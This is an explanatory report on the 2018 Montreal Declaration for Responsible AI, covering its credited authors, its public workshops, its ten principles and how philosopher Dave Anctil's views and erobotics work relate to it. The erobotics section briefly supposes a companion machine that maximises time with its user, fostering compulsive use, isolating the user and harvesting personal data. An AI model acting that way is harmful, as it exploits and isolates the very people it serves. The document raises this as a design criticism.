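# Dave Anctil and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI (2018)

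## Who wrote the Declaration, and where Dave Anctil appears in the record

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (the Declaration) is a set of ten ethical principles for people who build, sell, use or regulate AI. The principles range from well-being and privacy to human responsibility and ecological sustainability. Université de Montréal opened the project on 3 November 2017 with a preliminary version built on seven values, according to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, a page that reproduces the organisers' account. The final text came out on 4 December 2018. *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Mila, 2018) reports that the university unveiled it together with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder. Mila is a Montreal AI research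 institute that backed the text. The organisers aimed to provide an ethical framework for AI, steer the digital transition so that everyone gains from it, and open a national and international discussion.

Dave Anctil, a philosopher who teaches at a Montreal college, recommended the Declaration to readers of a student blog three months after it appeared. He has since worked in Quebec AI ethics, a fairly small field that includes several of the Declaration's authors. Whether he also helped to make the Declaration can mostly be checked against the organisers' detailed credits.

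### Anctil's career

According to his author profile at The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the general public, Anctil has a doctorate in political philosophy and has taught since 2010 at Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf, a Quebec college for students between secondary school and university. He also lists an affiliation with Obvia, the Quebec-based observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology, and gives his fields as ethics, politics, social robotics and the cognitive science of AI. He was developing "erobotics", the study of beneficial erotic machines, with Simon Dubé, then a doctoral student at Concordia University.

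AI appears late in Anctil's published work. *Bibliographie Dave Anctil* (2022), a list kept by the librarians at Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf, starts with almost two decades of political theory. Anctil wrote a master's thesis on Hannah Arendt (2003) and a doctoral thesis, for Université de Montréal and Paris 1, on political liberty and the democratisation of military affairs from Machiavelli to Rousseau (2008). He published some two dozen essays and book reviews in the journal *L'Action nationale*, co-wrote textbooks on political ideologies and political regimes, and worked on editions of Hobbes, Rousseau and Mill. The first entry on robots is "Foundations of Erobotics", which he and Dubé published in 2020. For 2017 and 2018, when the Declaration took shape, the librarians list only a dictionary article on the Quebec philosopher Michel Seymour.

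His later lectures combine the two interests. Obvia lists a talk called "Robopolis", on the political philosophy of AI, in which he discussed the growing capacity of large AI models to act as agents. By autumn 2025 he had given a fourth "Robopolis" lecture, at a Quebec college. According to the programme from Cégep Garneau (2025), he moves from Hobbes to AI, arguing that technology giants and their billionaire heads are the first existential threat to the sovereign state and that democratic states do not take that threat seriously.

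### The credited authors

The project team published *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) under the name Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable. On the last page of the principles, the team credits the drafting to a scientific group from several disciplines and universities, which drew on a public consultation and on talks with experts and interested parties. The team then lists eighteen people in alphabetical order, each with a post, and Anctil is not among them.

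Five of the 18 are philosophers: Marc-Antoine Dilhac and Christine Tappolet of Université de Montréal, Martin Gibert of the Centre de recherche en éthique (a Montreal ethics research centre), Jocelyn Maclure of Université Laval, and Peter Railton of the University of Michigan. Four are computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was scientific director of Mila. Joëlle Pineau of McGill University also ran a Facebook AI laboratory. Sébastien Gambs held a research chair in privacy and the ethics of big data, and François Laviolette directed a big-data centre at Laval. The others came from law, design, public health, industrial relations, library science, bioethics, research management and the study of organisations. Half of the 18 belonged to Université de Montréal. All 18 listed a university or research institute as an affiliation, and none listed a college such as Brébeuf.

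The credits do not show which of the 18 wrote which parts of the text, so they cannot confirm whether Gambs worked on the privacy principle or the two law professors on the one on responsibility. The roles of the three people who ran the project are clearer because the team described them in a second set of credits. Dilhac, Christophe Abrassart and Nathalie Voarino directed Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), a report of more than 300 pages. The principles fill roughly the first twenty pages, and the report also covers the method, the public workshops and policy recommendations.

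Dilhac had the largest role. He started the project, headed the committee that drew up the Declaration, and was one of the two scientific directors of the co-construction. This was the organisers' name for developing the principles and recommendations with citizens, experts and interested organisations. The OECD's profile page, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, also states that he started the project in 2017 and chaired its scientific committee. The other scientific director was Abrassart, a professor in the university's design school who co-directed a laboratory on the future of cities. He and Dilhac wrote Part 1 of the report, on the method. Voarino, a doctoral candidate in bioethics, was scientific coordinator of the whole team. She also worked on the workshops and helped analyse their results.

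A small staff supported the three directors. Anne-Marie Savoie, an adviser in the university's research administration, coordinated the report; Camille Vézy, a doctoral candidate in communication, helped with its contents; others edited, translated and designed it. The university's repository lists the three directors, Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, as authors of the *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2018), and Savoie and Vézy among the contributors. Anctil had no credited role in the report either.

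### Lists of smaller contributions

The organisers recorded many contributions other than drafting. At the end of Part 1, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable printed six lists of individuals, from workshop participants to the people who arranged the Paris sessions. Gibert (2018) is the sole author of Part 5, *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, which covers the online questionnaire and the written briefs sent in by the public. The places to check for Anctil's name are the six lists, the Part 5 author credit, and the credits of the Declaration and of the full report, nine in all.

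| Where the names appear | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, credits | 18 | Wrote the Declaration |
| Full report, credits | 10 | Directed, coordinated, edited, translated or designed the report |
| Part 1, workshop participants | about 220 | Attended a workshop in Quebec or Paris and agreed to be named |
| Part 1, co-construction team | 38 | Worked on the workshops |
| Part 1, consulted experts | 16 | Advised the organisers |
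| Part 1, management team | 3 | Administration, partners and communications |
| Part 1, research and analysis team | 10 | Research and analysis for the project |
| Part 1, Paris coordination | 4 | Coordinated the work in Paris |
| Part 5, author | 1 | Reported on the questionnaire and briefs |

Anctil's name is in none of the nine. In the alphabetical list of participants it would fall between Rana Alvabi and Alejandro Arreola-Alvarado.

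These lists do not cover every document in the project. Parts 2, 3, 4 and 6 of the report, which contain a survey of AI ethics recommendations from around the world, accounts of the winter and autumn consultations, and the policy recommendations, have their own credits. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018) also published an interim account of the public deliberations in June 2018. A credit in one of these documents would make someone a contributor to that document, which is a much smaller role than being an author of the ten principles.

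Anctil's absence from the Declaration's credits is almost conclusive evidence that he was not an author. The credits exist to identify its authors, and the organisers defined authorship broadly enough to include a doctoral candidate and a professor from another country. They also tended to record the same people repeatedly, which makes it less likely that they missed someone who helped draft it. Eleven of the 18 authors appear in at least one of the other eight lists, and Gibert appears in three, for attending workshops, helping to run them and writing Part 5.

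In March 2019, three months after the Declaration's launch, a Brébeuf student, Marc-André Otis, asked Anctil what qualified him to talk about AI and whether he had ever worked directly in the field. *Let's Talk About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Otis, 2019) reports that Anctil cited about 15 years of studying military systems and his recent research on robotics and sexuality. He did not mention the Declaration in that answer, and brought it up later only as something worth reading. That would be an odd omission for a co-author of a widely publicised text on AI ethics. He also said he had only just begun to teach about AI, so the "since 2010" in his profile probably refers to his post at the college, not to teaching about AI.

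Anctil's profile at The Conversation doesn't mention the Declaration, and neither does the Brébeuf bibliography. The bibliography is stronger evidence that he didn't co-write it, because the librarians went back as far as a 2002 book review and would be very unlikely to leave out a co-authored international declaration if they had known of one. Neither document would be likely to include an afternoon at a workshop, though.

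Anctil did, however, take his doctorate at Université de Montréal, the institution that launched the project, and he lived and taught ethics in the city where much of the work took place. His later ties are closer. *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, lists Dilhac as a co-director at Obvia, the observatory with which Anctil is affiliated. Well after 2018, Anctil gave his "Robopolis" talk on large AI models in a series that Obvia runs jointly with the Centre de recherche en éthique. At the time of the Declaration, Tappolet was the centre's director, Dilhac led its work on ethics and politics, and Gibert and Abrassart were members or researchers there. These ties make it quite believable that Anctil knew some of the authors and talked to them about their project, but they are not evidence that he did.

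Anctil did sign a different Montreal Declaration, on animal exploitation. In October 2022, several hundred academics in moral and political philosophy, from some forty countries, condemned the exploitation of animals as unjust and morally indefensible. Researchers associated with the Centre de recherche en éthique and a Montreal group on environmental and animal ethics had initiated the appeal. *L'appel de quatre cents philosophes* (Médias citoyens Diois, 2022) includes the text and its signatories under the heading "Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation". Anctil signed as a researcher in "technophilosophy" at Obvia, an AI observatory, and Gibert signed too. Someone searching for Anctil and "Montreal Declaration" could easily find this list, see Obvia beside his name, and mistake it for the AI declaration, though whether anyone has done so is unknown.

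Attendance at a workshop is much harder to rule out than authorship. More than 500 people took part in the project's 15 deliberation workshops, but the organisers printed only the names of participants who agreed to it, about 220 people, so a participant had a less than even chance of being listed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Montreal ethicist with Anctil's interests had a one-in-five chance of attending, and that he was as willing as the average participant to be named. His absence from the list would then lower that chance to roughly one in eight, which makes it only weak evidence that he did not attend.

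People could also take part in several ways that left no individual names in these lists. For the autumn 2018 consultations, the organisers thanked whole groups: students at a research event, members of a coalition for cultural diversity, and trade union officials and staff who had spent a day discussing AI. The participants' list covers only workshops, so it would not include someone who only filled in the online questionnaire. Someone who spoke informally with Dilhac or emailed comments on a draft would not be listed for that unless the organisers counted them as a consulted expert.

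A signature on the Declaration means that a person supports the finished text, and anyone could sign without having helped write it. On the project's website, *I sign the Declaration* lets citizens and organisations add their names, and visitors can open a list of each. Mila invited all citizens to sign on the day of the launch.

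## How the public deliberations worked and what they changed

A scientific committee of nine, including Dilhac, Bengio, Gibert and Tappolet, wrote the preliminary version of the Declaration. Université de Montréal presented it in November 2017 at the close of a two-day forum on the social effects of AI. All nine were later credited as authors of the final text. Anctil was not on the committee. Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) explain in *Démarche et méthodologie* that the committee kept the draft simple and consensual so that the public could interpret it and fill it out.

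The draft paired each of seven values (well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility) with a one-sentence principle. Under these principles, AI development should ultimately aim at the good of all sentient beings. It should promote human autonomy and keep the autonomy of computer systems under responsible control. It should also seek to eliminate discrimination, for example by gender, age, disability or ethnic origin. The committee called for privacy safeguards and for users to have access to their personal data and to the kinds of information an algorithm uses. It wanted AI to promote critical thinking, protect people from propaganda and manipulation, and encourage informed participation in public life, cooperation and debate. It held AI developers responsible for working against the risks of their innovations.

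### The workshops and other consultations

The workshops began in February 2018 with about thirty students at a winter school. Most later workshops were citizen cafés, three-hour meetings in public libraries open to anyone. After a half-hour introduction to AI and its ethics, tables of six to ten people, each with a facilitator, discussed a scenario set in the future. They then wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020, announcing a measure that Quebec had taken.

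The co-construction days followed the same steps at a slower pace and included more experts and interested organisations. The organisers held one in Montreal on 13 March and another in Quebec City on 6 April. Participants spent the morning on the ethical issues of 2025 and the afternoon on recommendations for 2018 to 2020. They worked from a booklet with the seven draft principles, a glossary and examples of possible measures.

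Nine people wrote the scenarios, and Anctil was again not among them. Between February and May, participants debated 18 of them in table groups, covering five areas: health, education, work, the smart city, and policing and justice. In one scenario, an insurer uses a man's personal data to demand that he change his way of life. In another, a judge grants probation against an algorithm's advice.

People could also answer an online questionnaire or send a written brief. By June 2018, a little over 80 people had answered the questionnaire, which had 35 questions grouped under the seven values, according to the interim account by Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable. Almost all of them rejected autonomous weapons that kill people and wanted to know who receives their personal data. Most feared that the pursuit of profit would lead AI astray, but others thought private companies were the best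 guarantee against political control. The team had also received 15 briefs, from senders including Quebec's order of engineers, its privacy commission and private citizens.

The team planned autumn workshops in Quebec, Ontario and Europe on subjects that the first scenarios had barely touched, including the environment, propaganda, security and the arts. It appears to have carried out a smaller programme. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists a discussion with arts organisations on 25 September, a workshop at the Canadian embassy's cultural centre in Paris on 9 October, and a day with about 50 trade union officials and employees on 17 October. Voarino presented the earlier results at a student research event the next day. None of the listed autumn events was specifically about the environment, and none took place in Ontario.

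The organisers report about 15 workshops with more than 500 participants, but they date them inconsistently. Dilhac and Abrassart place the workshops within three months in their summary, from February to October in their introduction, and from February to November a few pages later. The interim account from June gave the same two figures for February to April alone. The list of events shows 14 workshops and cafés in those months, so the team probably carried its spring totals into the December report without adding the autumn sessions. If so, the true total for the year is somewhat higher.

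### One table's work: the self-driving car and the street

Dilhac and Abrassart describe two discussion tables in detail, and the one on self-driving cars shows how a scenario led to proposals. The scenario is set in autumn 2025, after two Montreal boroughs have reorganised traffic around self-driving electric cars. The cars normally travel at 25 km/h, but at rush hour they may reach 50 km/h on some main roads, where the city has put up barriers to stop pedestrians from crossing. The cars run in an "altruistic" mode, which protects the greatest number of people in an accident, even if this harms the passenger.

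Cyclists who resent the loss of public space hold protest rides, and some throw themselves in front of cars, knowing that the cars' setting will protect them. Robin, worried for his partner Samia, switches her car to a "selfish" mode without telling her. When Laurène, a protester, crosses the barrier and jumps in front of the car, it does not react as she expects. Technicians at the traffic control centre have not slowed it down either, and she is seriously injured.

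Eight residents discussed this scenario for three hours in a Montreal library. This was apparently the Mordecai-Richler library on 10 March, since the interim account attributes one of the same proposals to a table there. The residents were interested in new technology, and they walked or cycled with their families. They wrote their worries on sticky notes and grouped them under the draft's principles. They worried that people might become too dependent on the cars, that planners might lay out roads differently in poor and rich neighbourhoods, and that someone could trace every journey. They also asked who would be responsible for an accident.

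After about 45 minutes they voted with coloured stickers for the issues that seemed most pressing for 2025:

- **Security:** a centralised traffic system would be easy to hack, so the city would be trading smoother traffic for greater vulnerability.
- **Justice:** some people could face exclusion if a car's settings depended on social class, with VIP settings for a trip through a poor area.
- **Well-being and autonomy:** people would lose spontaneity and freedom of movement, and the system would track their location.

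Security was not one of the seven values, and the participants added it themselves.

The group then proposed six measures for 2018 to 2020, of which Dilhac and Abrassart present three: training in collective vigilance, similar to a driving licence; a committee of different interested parties with real power to decide about incidents and injustices; and an evaluation of the city's urban plan during the transition. The group's front page, dated 13 March 2020, announced the first workshop in "autonomous mobility literacy", where Quebec's public libraries teach people how to share the street with self-driving cars, how the algorithms' settings work and how to join the city's decision-making committee.

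Dilhac and Abrassart call the group's priorities original because studies of self-driving cars more often deal with security, responsibility and privacy than with justice, well-being and autonomy. They also welcome the move away from the trolley problem, the dilemma about whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, which the Moral Machine project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applies to cars. But some of this originality came from the organisers, who had written the story to start a debate on sharing the street and had classified that as an issue of justice in their planning notes. The worry about settings that vary by class does seem to be the group's own.

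### What the tables ranked highest

The interim account gives results for 45 tables from the winter phase. Each table chose two or three priority issues, and the team then matched these to the seven draft values.

| Draft value | Tables that gave it priority, of 45 | What happened to it in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 29 | Kept |
| Autonomy | 26 | Kept |
| Privacy | 25 | Kept, as privacy and intimacy |
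| Well-being | 23 | Kept |
| Knowledge | 21 | Dropped as a separate value |
| Justice | 21 | Split into equity and diversity |
| Democracy | 16 | Kept |

Responsibility came first, followed by autonomy and privacy, with privacy only one table behind autonomy. The order depended heavily on the scenarios. Ten of the 12 health tables gave priority to responsibility, compared with five of the 11 smart-city tables, where autonomy led with nine. With fewer health tables and more smart-city tables, autonomy could easily have come first. The counts add up to 161, more than three per table, so the team must often have counted one issue under several values.

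### From seven values to ten principles

The drafters kept five of the draft values and split justice into two principles, equity and diversity. They then added prudence, solidarity and ecological sustainability, bringing the total to ten principles.

Participants can reasonably claim credit for four of the changes. By June the team had noticed that participants used "justice" to mean both avoiding discrimination and sharing the benefits of AI fairly, and it suggested a separate principle for each. It traced prudence to repeated worries about whether people could trust AI systems, and about the systems' reliability and security, the issue that participants at the self-driving car table had added. It also recorded concern about the energy and materials that AI consumes. The evidence that participants prompted the sustainability principle is weaker than for the others, since it consists mainly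 of one participant's complaint that people forget the environmental impact of storing data. The team said that the winter scenarios had hardly dealt with the environment.

Participants also asked for algorithmic decisions to be explained in terms ordinary people could understand. The team considered a separate principle of transparency, which it called explicability in December, but the drafters instead included much of this demand in the principle of democratic participation.

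The origin of the solidarity principle is harder to trace. Neither the June nor the December account lists it among the candidate principles, and Dilhac and Abrassart do not attribute it to participants. It could plausibly have grown out of a worry, raised in every sector, that AI would weaken human relationships, such as those between doctors and patients. But the drafters themselves seem to have decided to turn that worry into a principle of solidarity.

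The removal of "knowledge" as a separate heading also looks like a drafting decision. Knowledge was a priority for as many tables as justice was, and for more tables than democracy was, and the organisers do not explain why they dropped it. Most of its content survived under autonomy, where the final text calls for digital literacy and critical thinking and opposes the use of AI to spread propaganda.

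Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that the drafters used their own judgment in writing the Declaration and did not simply record what people said in the workshops. The drafters chose principles that would cover the priority issues, balance the different values and fit together coherently, and the two directors say there is no ready-made formula for this choice. The process they describe has no stage at which participants approved the ten principles.

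### Who took part, and whom they could speak for

The organisers wanted their recommendations to have strong "democratic legitimacy", which depends partly on who took part. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, men and women attended in almost equal numbers, and a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34. They worked in 15 sectors, from research and health care to retail and transport, and about a third of respondents named more than one. The figures on sex cover only 227 of the 500 or more people who took part, so the balance may have been different among the rest.

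The participants were a young, educated group who chose to attend. The organisers recruited through universities, research centres, social media and the libraries, and held two of the winter workshops in an undergraduate course at Université de Montréal. Some participants were experts rather than ordinary members of the public. The second table that Dilhac and Abrassart describe, which discussed job losses, had almost ten researchers and experts and one citizen who had already been to a library workshop. At least seven of the Declaration's 18 authors are on the list of workshop participants.

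Dilhac and Abrassart answer that co-construction required participants to give reasons and propose measures, and was never meant to be an opinion poll. They argue that everyone should have a say because AI affects everyone. Experts were there to inform citizens, and taking part alongside them was supposed to reduce the experts' own biases. The directors set four conditions for good deliberation: diverse groups, reliable information, moderation, and many repeated small meetings.

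The organisers also appeal to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right and judges independently, a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement, and its reliability grows with the size of the group. For example, if each person has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of nine people will be right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The organisers admit that people who deliberate do not judge independently. They accept this because well-run discussion should make each participant more competent, and they held many small meetings to increase the number of participants.

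The theorem does little to support the Declaration's legitimacy. It applies to questions with a correct answer, but the organisers describe many of these choices as conflicts between values, such as whether a medical app may use data without consent if this would cure more people. It also assumes a vote, whereas a scientific team interpreted the discussions and chose the principles. In a joint brief submitted during the consultation, Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine warned that the project could become technocratic instead of truly democratic.

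Self-selection matters less if the aim was to find issues that the drafters had missed. The workshops did that fairly well, as the additions on security and the environment suggest. For example, at a café held at the Maison d'Haïti, a Haitian community centre in Montreal, secondary-school students and retired people from the neighbourhood discussed a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a way of showing affection, which no other group had raised with the same scenario. A broader mix of participants would probably have raised more such concerns. It is therefore reasonable to say that the drafters listened to the public, but there is much less support for saying that the Declaration represents public opinion.

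### The eight recommendations

The tables also produced 190 proposals for action. The organisers say that all tables agreed on three priorities: legal measures, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. These were the three most common kinds of proposal, but in the organisers' own interim counts they came from only 34, 29 and 26 of the 45 tables.

In December the team grouped its policy advice under algorithmic governance, digital literacy, diversity and inclusion, and ecological transition. The final part of the full report has eight recommendations, addressed mainly to Quebec and Canada:

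1. Create an independent organisation to study the social effects of AI and consult citizens.
2. Adopt a policy for auditing and certifying AI systems.
3. Give citizens the education they need to understand and question digital technology.
4. Include ethics in the training of people who design, develop and use AI.
5. Promote inclusive AI and prevent discrimination.
6. Protect democracy from political manipulation and profiling online.
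7. Develop AI internationally without abandoning poorer countries.
8. Make AI compatible with environmental sustainability.

The proposals for an independent organisation, certification and public education closely follow what workshop participants had asked for. The proposal on poorer countries has no obvious counterpart among those the team summarised in June, so it probably came from the experts who developed the recommendations after the workshops.

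## The ten principles, and how Anctil's own views compare

The drafters of the Declaration divided its ten principles into 62 numbered clauses. The official English text is Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its definition of an AI system ("AIS" in the clauses) is broad enough to include a chatbot, a household robot or the software behind a bank loan. Many clauses are easy to accept, such as the one requiring AI to help people improve their health. Each principle also has at least one clause that asks much more of companies or governments:

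1. Well-being. AI "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". People may use it to pursue their preferences only if they do not harm other sentient beings (1.2). Animals are sentient, so a system that helps a farm crowd more hens into a shed would probably fail.
2. Respect for autonomy. AI should give people more control over their lives. Public institutions must not use it to "promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life" (2.3), which could rule out a government app that rewards a frugal or devout way of life.
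3. Protection of privacy and intimacy. Companies must not make access to a digital service depend on users "abandoning control or ownership of their personal data" (3.6). Many free services earn their money from that data and would need another business model.
4. Solidarity. AI must be compatible with the bonds between people and between generations. Employers should not use it to replace people in "duties that require quality human relationships" (4.3), such as nursing, even where a machine would be cheaper.
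5. Democratic participation. Citizens must be able to examine, debate and control AI. If a system's decisions affect someone's life or reputation, its creators must find its processes intelligible (5.1). Engineers who use deep learning understand the mathematics but often cannot tell why a network reached a particular decision.
6. Equity. AI must contribute to a just society. Its development must "help eliminate relationships of domination" based on power, wealth or knowledge (6.2), so avoiding discrimination is not enough.
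7. Diversity inclusion. AI must not make people's opinions and ways of life more uniform. The public must have a choice of systems for each kind of service, to prevent "de facto monopolies" (7.6), which no developer can ensure alone.
8. Prudence. Everyone involved in developing AI must try to anticipate harm. Developers must test a system before putting it on the market, even if it is free, and open the tests to public authorities and stakeholders (8.3).
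9. Responsibility. AI must not lessen human responsibility. A human must take the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, "where time and circumstance permit" (9.2). This could include hiring, loans and school admissions.
10. Sustainable development. The drafters require "strong" environmental sustainability, which means that artificial capital cannot make up for lost natural resources. Manufacturers must minimise damage to ecosystems at every stage, from mining to disposal (10.3).

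Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's web page, *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, mistakenly prints clause 2.2 of the second principle twice and omits clause 2.3.

### How the principles fit together

The Montreal Declaration does not rank its principles, but it allows readers to give one more weight than another when circumstances call for it. Readers must also interpret the principles coherently, so that conflicts between them do not make them impossible to apply. As a general rule, one principle stops applying where another starts.

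For example, Dilhac told the House of Commons ethics committee that privacy may count for less in medicine than elsewhere if using the data improves patients' health and each patient consents (testimony published by openparliament.ca). The first condition comes from the well-being principle and the second from the autonomy principle.

This case is easy because patients who freely consent keep much of the control that the privacy principle protects. The organisers give a harder example, a medical app that could cure more people by using data without consent. Dilhac's second condition rules out using the data this way, so a lack of consent is decisive here even though autonomy does not officially outrank well-being.

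The choice between "must" and "should" gives readers some further guidance, but the English and French versions do not always match. In the English version of clause 9.2, a human "must" take the final decision, with an exception for time and circumstance. In the French text from Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, a human "should" (*devrait*) take it, with no exception. The drafters do not state which version prevails.

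### Whether to release a powerful AI system

Suppose a university laboratory wants to let anyone download an AI system it trained to design medicines. Someone could also use the system to design a poison. Under clause 5.10, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", and clause 6.7 supports shared algorithms and open data. But under clause 8.2, "it is prudent to restrict open access" when misuse is highly probable and endangers public health or safety.

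When the danger is clear, the rules give a usable answer. On a coherent reading, the laboratory would publish its general findings and withhold the system itself. Clause 5.5 makes a similar exception, opening the code of public authorities' decision-making algorithms to everyone unless misuse carries a high risk of serious danger. The laboratory could not keep its system entirely secret, because clause 5.3 gives public authorities and stakeholders access to the code so they can check it.

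They are less helpful when the danger is uncertain. If a million people download the system and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of trying to misuse it, the chance that at least one tries is over 99.99%. In the English version, the high probability refers to the misuse, so clause 8.2 could apply even if most attempts would fail. In the French version, it seems to refer to a "serious danger", so the laboratory would have reason to withhold the system only if serious harm was likely. The laboratory could reasonably reach opposite decisions under the two texts.

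Neither version of clause 8.2 covers a small chance of a catastrophe. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, but 1% is not a high probability. The general duty to anticipate harm would still support caution, but if that duty is enough to justify withholding a system, clause 8.2's high-probability condition has little purpose. The Montreal Declaration does not name anyone to settle such questions. Withholding a system also leaves it under its developer's sole control, which could contribute to the monopolies that clause 7.6 is meant to prevent.

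### Blame when a reliable system causes harm

Under clause 9.5, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used a system for harm it causes if the system is "proven to be reliable and to have been used as intended". Similarly, a doctor who correctly prescribes a well-tested drug is not at fault if the patient has a rare reaction.

The glossary makes the clause much weaker by defining reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, "strictly superior to chance". Under a literal reading, a diagnostic system that misjudges 490 patients in 1,000 is reliable. The drafters also seem to assume that chance always means 50%. But if one person in 100 has a disease, a system that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time and never finds a case.

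Other clauses exclude the worst results. Clause 8.3 requires "strict" reliability before a system goes on the market, so the developers of the 51% system would be at fault for selling it. Clause 6.1 forbids discrimination. Suppose a system is right for 98% of 900 majority patients but only 68% of 100 minority patients. It is right 95% of the time overall, but its developers could still be to blame for the gap between the two groups. Clause 9.5 makes most sense as protection for people who have met all the other requirements, which is probably what the drafters intended.

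Even then, an injured person may have no one to hold responsible, because clause 9.1 allows only humans to bear responsibility for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations. The law could still compensate them without assigning blame, for example through an insurance fund. Clause 4.6 supports this idea by calling for people to share risks more fairly, although neither clause mentions compensation.

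### Anctil's interview of March 2019

When Otis interviewed him for the Brébeuf student blog, Anctil was teaching a course called "Penser l'intelligence artificielle" (Thinking about artificial intelligence). He said the main ethical issues were well known, and gave as examples building beneficial, unbiased systems with democratic goals, protecting workers, and limiting AI in warfare. He then recommended the Declaration, saying "It's all there."

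This is broadly right, but the Declaration covers some of his issues more fully than others. It addresses bias directly. It calls for decent working conditions and shared economic benefits, but does not require employers to protect jobs. Clause 9.3 reserves the decision to kill for humans, but does not stop an army from using AI for cyberattacks or to suggest targets that a human then approves.

Anctil then gave what he called his "personal, different take". He had spent much of his life studying war, domination and genocide, and for him the real question was "can we create better versions of ourselves to help protect mankind against itself?" He hoped that intelligent systems could help people make better decisions about the environment and the economy, and improve courts and democratic institutions. He did not know whether this would work, but he thought people had to try.

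Anctil feared climate change and the concentration of wealth more than a takeover by computers and robots. He thought billionaires controlled the world and that its wealth mostly benefited the richest 1%. He was more worried about military AI, and called an arms race with China "a reality". He warned of armed robots and of systems that could manipulate people through social media or bring down infrastructure.

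### Where the two agree and differ

Anctil and the drafters agree on a good deal. He wanted democratic decisions, ethics and law to control new technology, and they call for "democratic scrutiny, debate, and control". Both want less inequality and oppose the use of AI for mass manipulation. He expected people to work alongside intelligent systems, which clause 4.2 encourages. On The Conversation, he describes part of his work as the democratisation of AI and robotics, which fits the drafters' support for digital literacy in clause 2.4. Since he called the main issues well known, this agreement is not evidence that either influenced the other.

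The Montreal Declaration, however, focuses mainly on preventing AI from harming people, while Anctil asks whether AI could prevent people from harming themselves. For example, most of its tenth principle, on the environment, concerns AI's own energy use, waste and supply chains. The preamble mentions help with the climate as one possible benefit of AI, but such help is central to Anctil's hopes.

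His hope for better collective judgement is harder to reconcile with the preamble, where the drafters warn that the "first danger" of AI is the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. They add that numbers cannot determine what is morally valuable or socially desirable.

The seriousness of the conflict depends on what Anctil wanted machines to do. An AI system could forecast how much each of three city budgets would cut emissions and leave the council to choose one. The council would have better information and would still decide whether the costs were shared fairly. The drafters could accept that system, but not one that imposed a budget because its judgment was better than the council's. Anctil probably meant the first kind, since he said AI could "help us" decide and insisted on democratic control. But his phrase "better versions of ourselves" is more ambitious,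 and he did not explain what would happen if people rejected good advice.

Clause 9.2 raises a related problem. It covers decisions that affect a particular person, so it applies more directly to Anctil's hope for better courts than to his hope for better climate policy. A judge could use an AI system's advice and still make the final decision. But if the system was usually right, judges might start approving its recommendations automatically, and their decisions would no longer be "free and informed" as the clause requires.

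### Erotic machines and human relationships

Four months after the interview, Dubé and Anctil (2019) made a public case for erobotics in *Beyond sex robots*. They use "erobot" for any artificial erotic agent, including robots, chatbots and virtual partners. They suggest that erobots could give pleasure to people who have trouble finding partners, help trauma victims become comfortable with their bodies again, and teach people about consent. They also ask who should be allowed to use erobots and how erobots might change sexual norms.

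Dubé and Anctil discuss the risks in more detail in *Foundations of Erobotics* (2020). The two contributed equally to the ideas, and Dubé led the writing. One of their worries is that popular traits will crowd out the rest. They imagine a supply of 150 traits, of which 90% of users choose only 60%. If an automated system then adjusts the supply to demand, the other 40% could gradually disappear, and with them much of the variety in human sexuality. The drafters express a similar worry in clause 7.1, which opposes standardised behaviour and opinions.

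Dubé and Anctil also criticise the usual way of designing AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed goal. A machine that has to make its user happy might try to maximise the time they spend together. It could then encourage compulsive use, isolate the user from other people and gather as much personal data as possible.

Their solution comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction, and Russell also recommends limiting how certain it can become. This approach would help keep people in control, as the drafters want. It also suggests one way Anctil's hope for machine-aided judgement could avoid the false certainty the drafters warn against.

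Four clauses of the Declaration are especially relevant to these proposals:

| Clause | What the drafters ask | How erobots compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Avoid creating dependency by capturing attention, or by imitating humans in ways that could cause confusion | Dubé and Anctil share the worry about dependency, but many erobots imitate humans by design |
| 4.1 | Protect fulfilling human relationships and reduce isolation | Erobots could offer company and practice for relationships, or leave users more isolated |
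| 4.2 | Support collaboration with and between humans | Use under a therapist's supervision fits well; private use has little to do with this clause |
| 4.3 | Do not replace people where the work requires a good human relationship | Erobots could replace sexual surrogates, who work with clients in therapy |

Clause 2.6 does not rule out an openly artificial partner, since its user would not mistake it for a human. The French version mentions only the imitation of human appearance, so it might not cover a chatbot with a convincing voice. Whether erobots comply with clause 4.1 depends on how they affect people's relationships. Dubé and Anctil acknowledge that research is scarce and that the most advanced erobots are not yet widespread, so their claims about benefits are still mostly predictions.

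The remedy is itself in tension with clause 3.4. A machine that learns someone's sexual preferences and nudges their behaviour needs a detailed profile of them, which the clause permits only with free and informed consent. Dubé and Anctil want erobots to ask for consent before, during and after erotic interactions, but agreeing to an interaction doesn't mean agreeing to be profiled.

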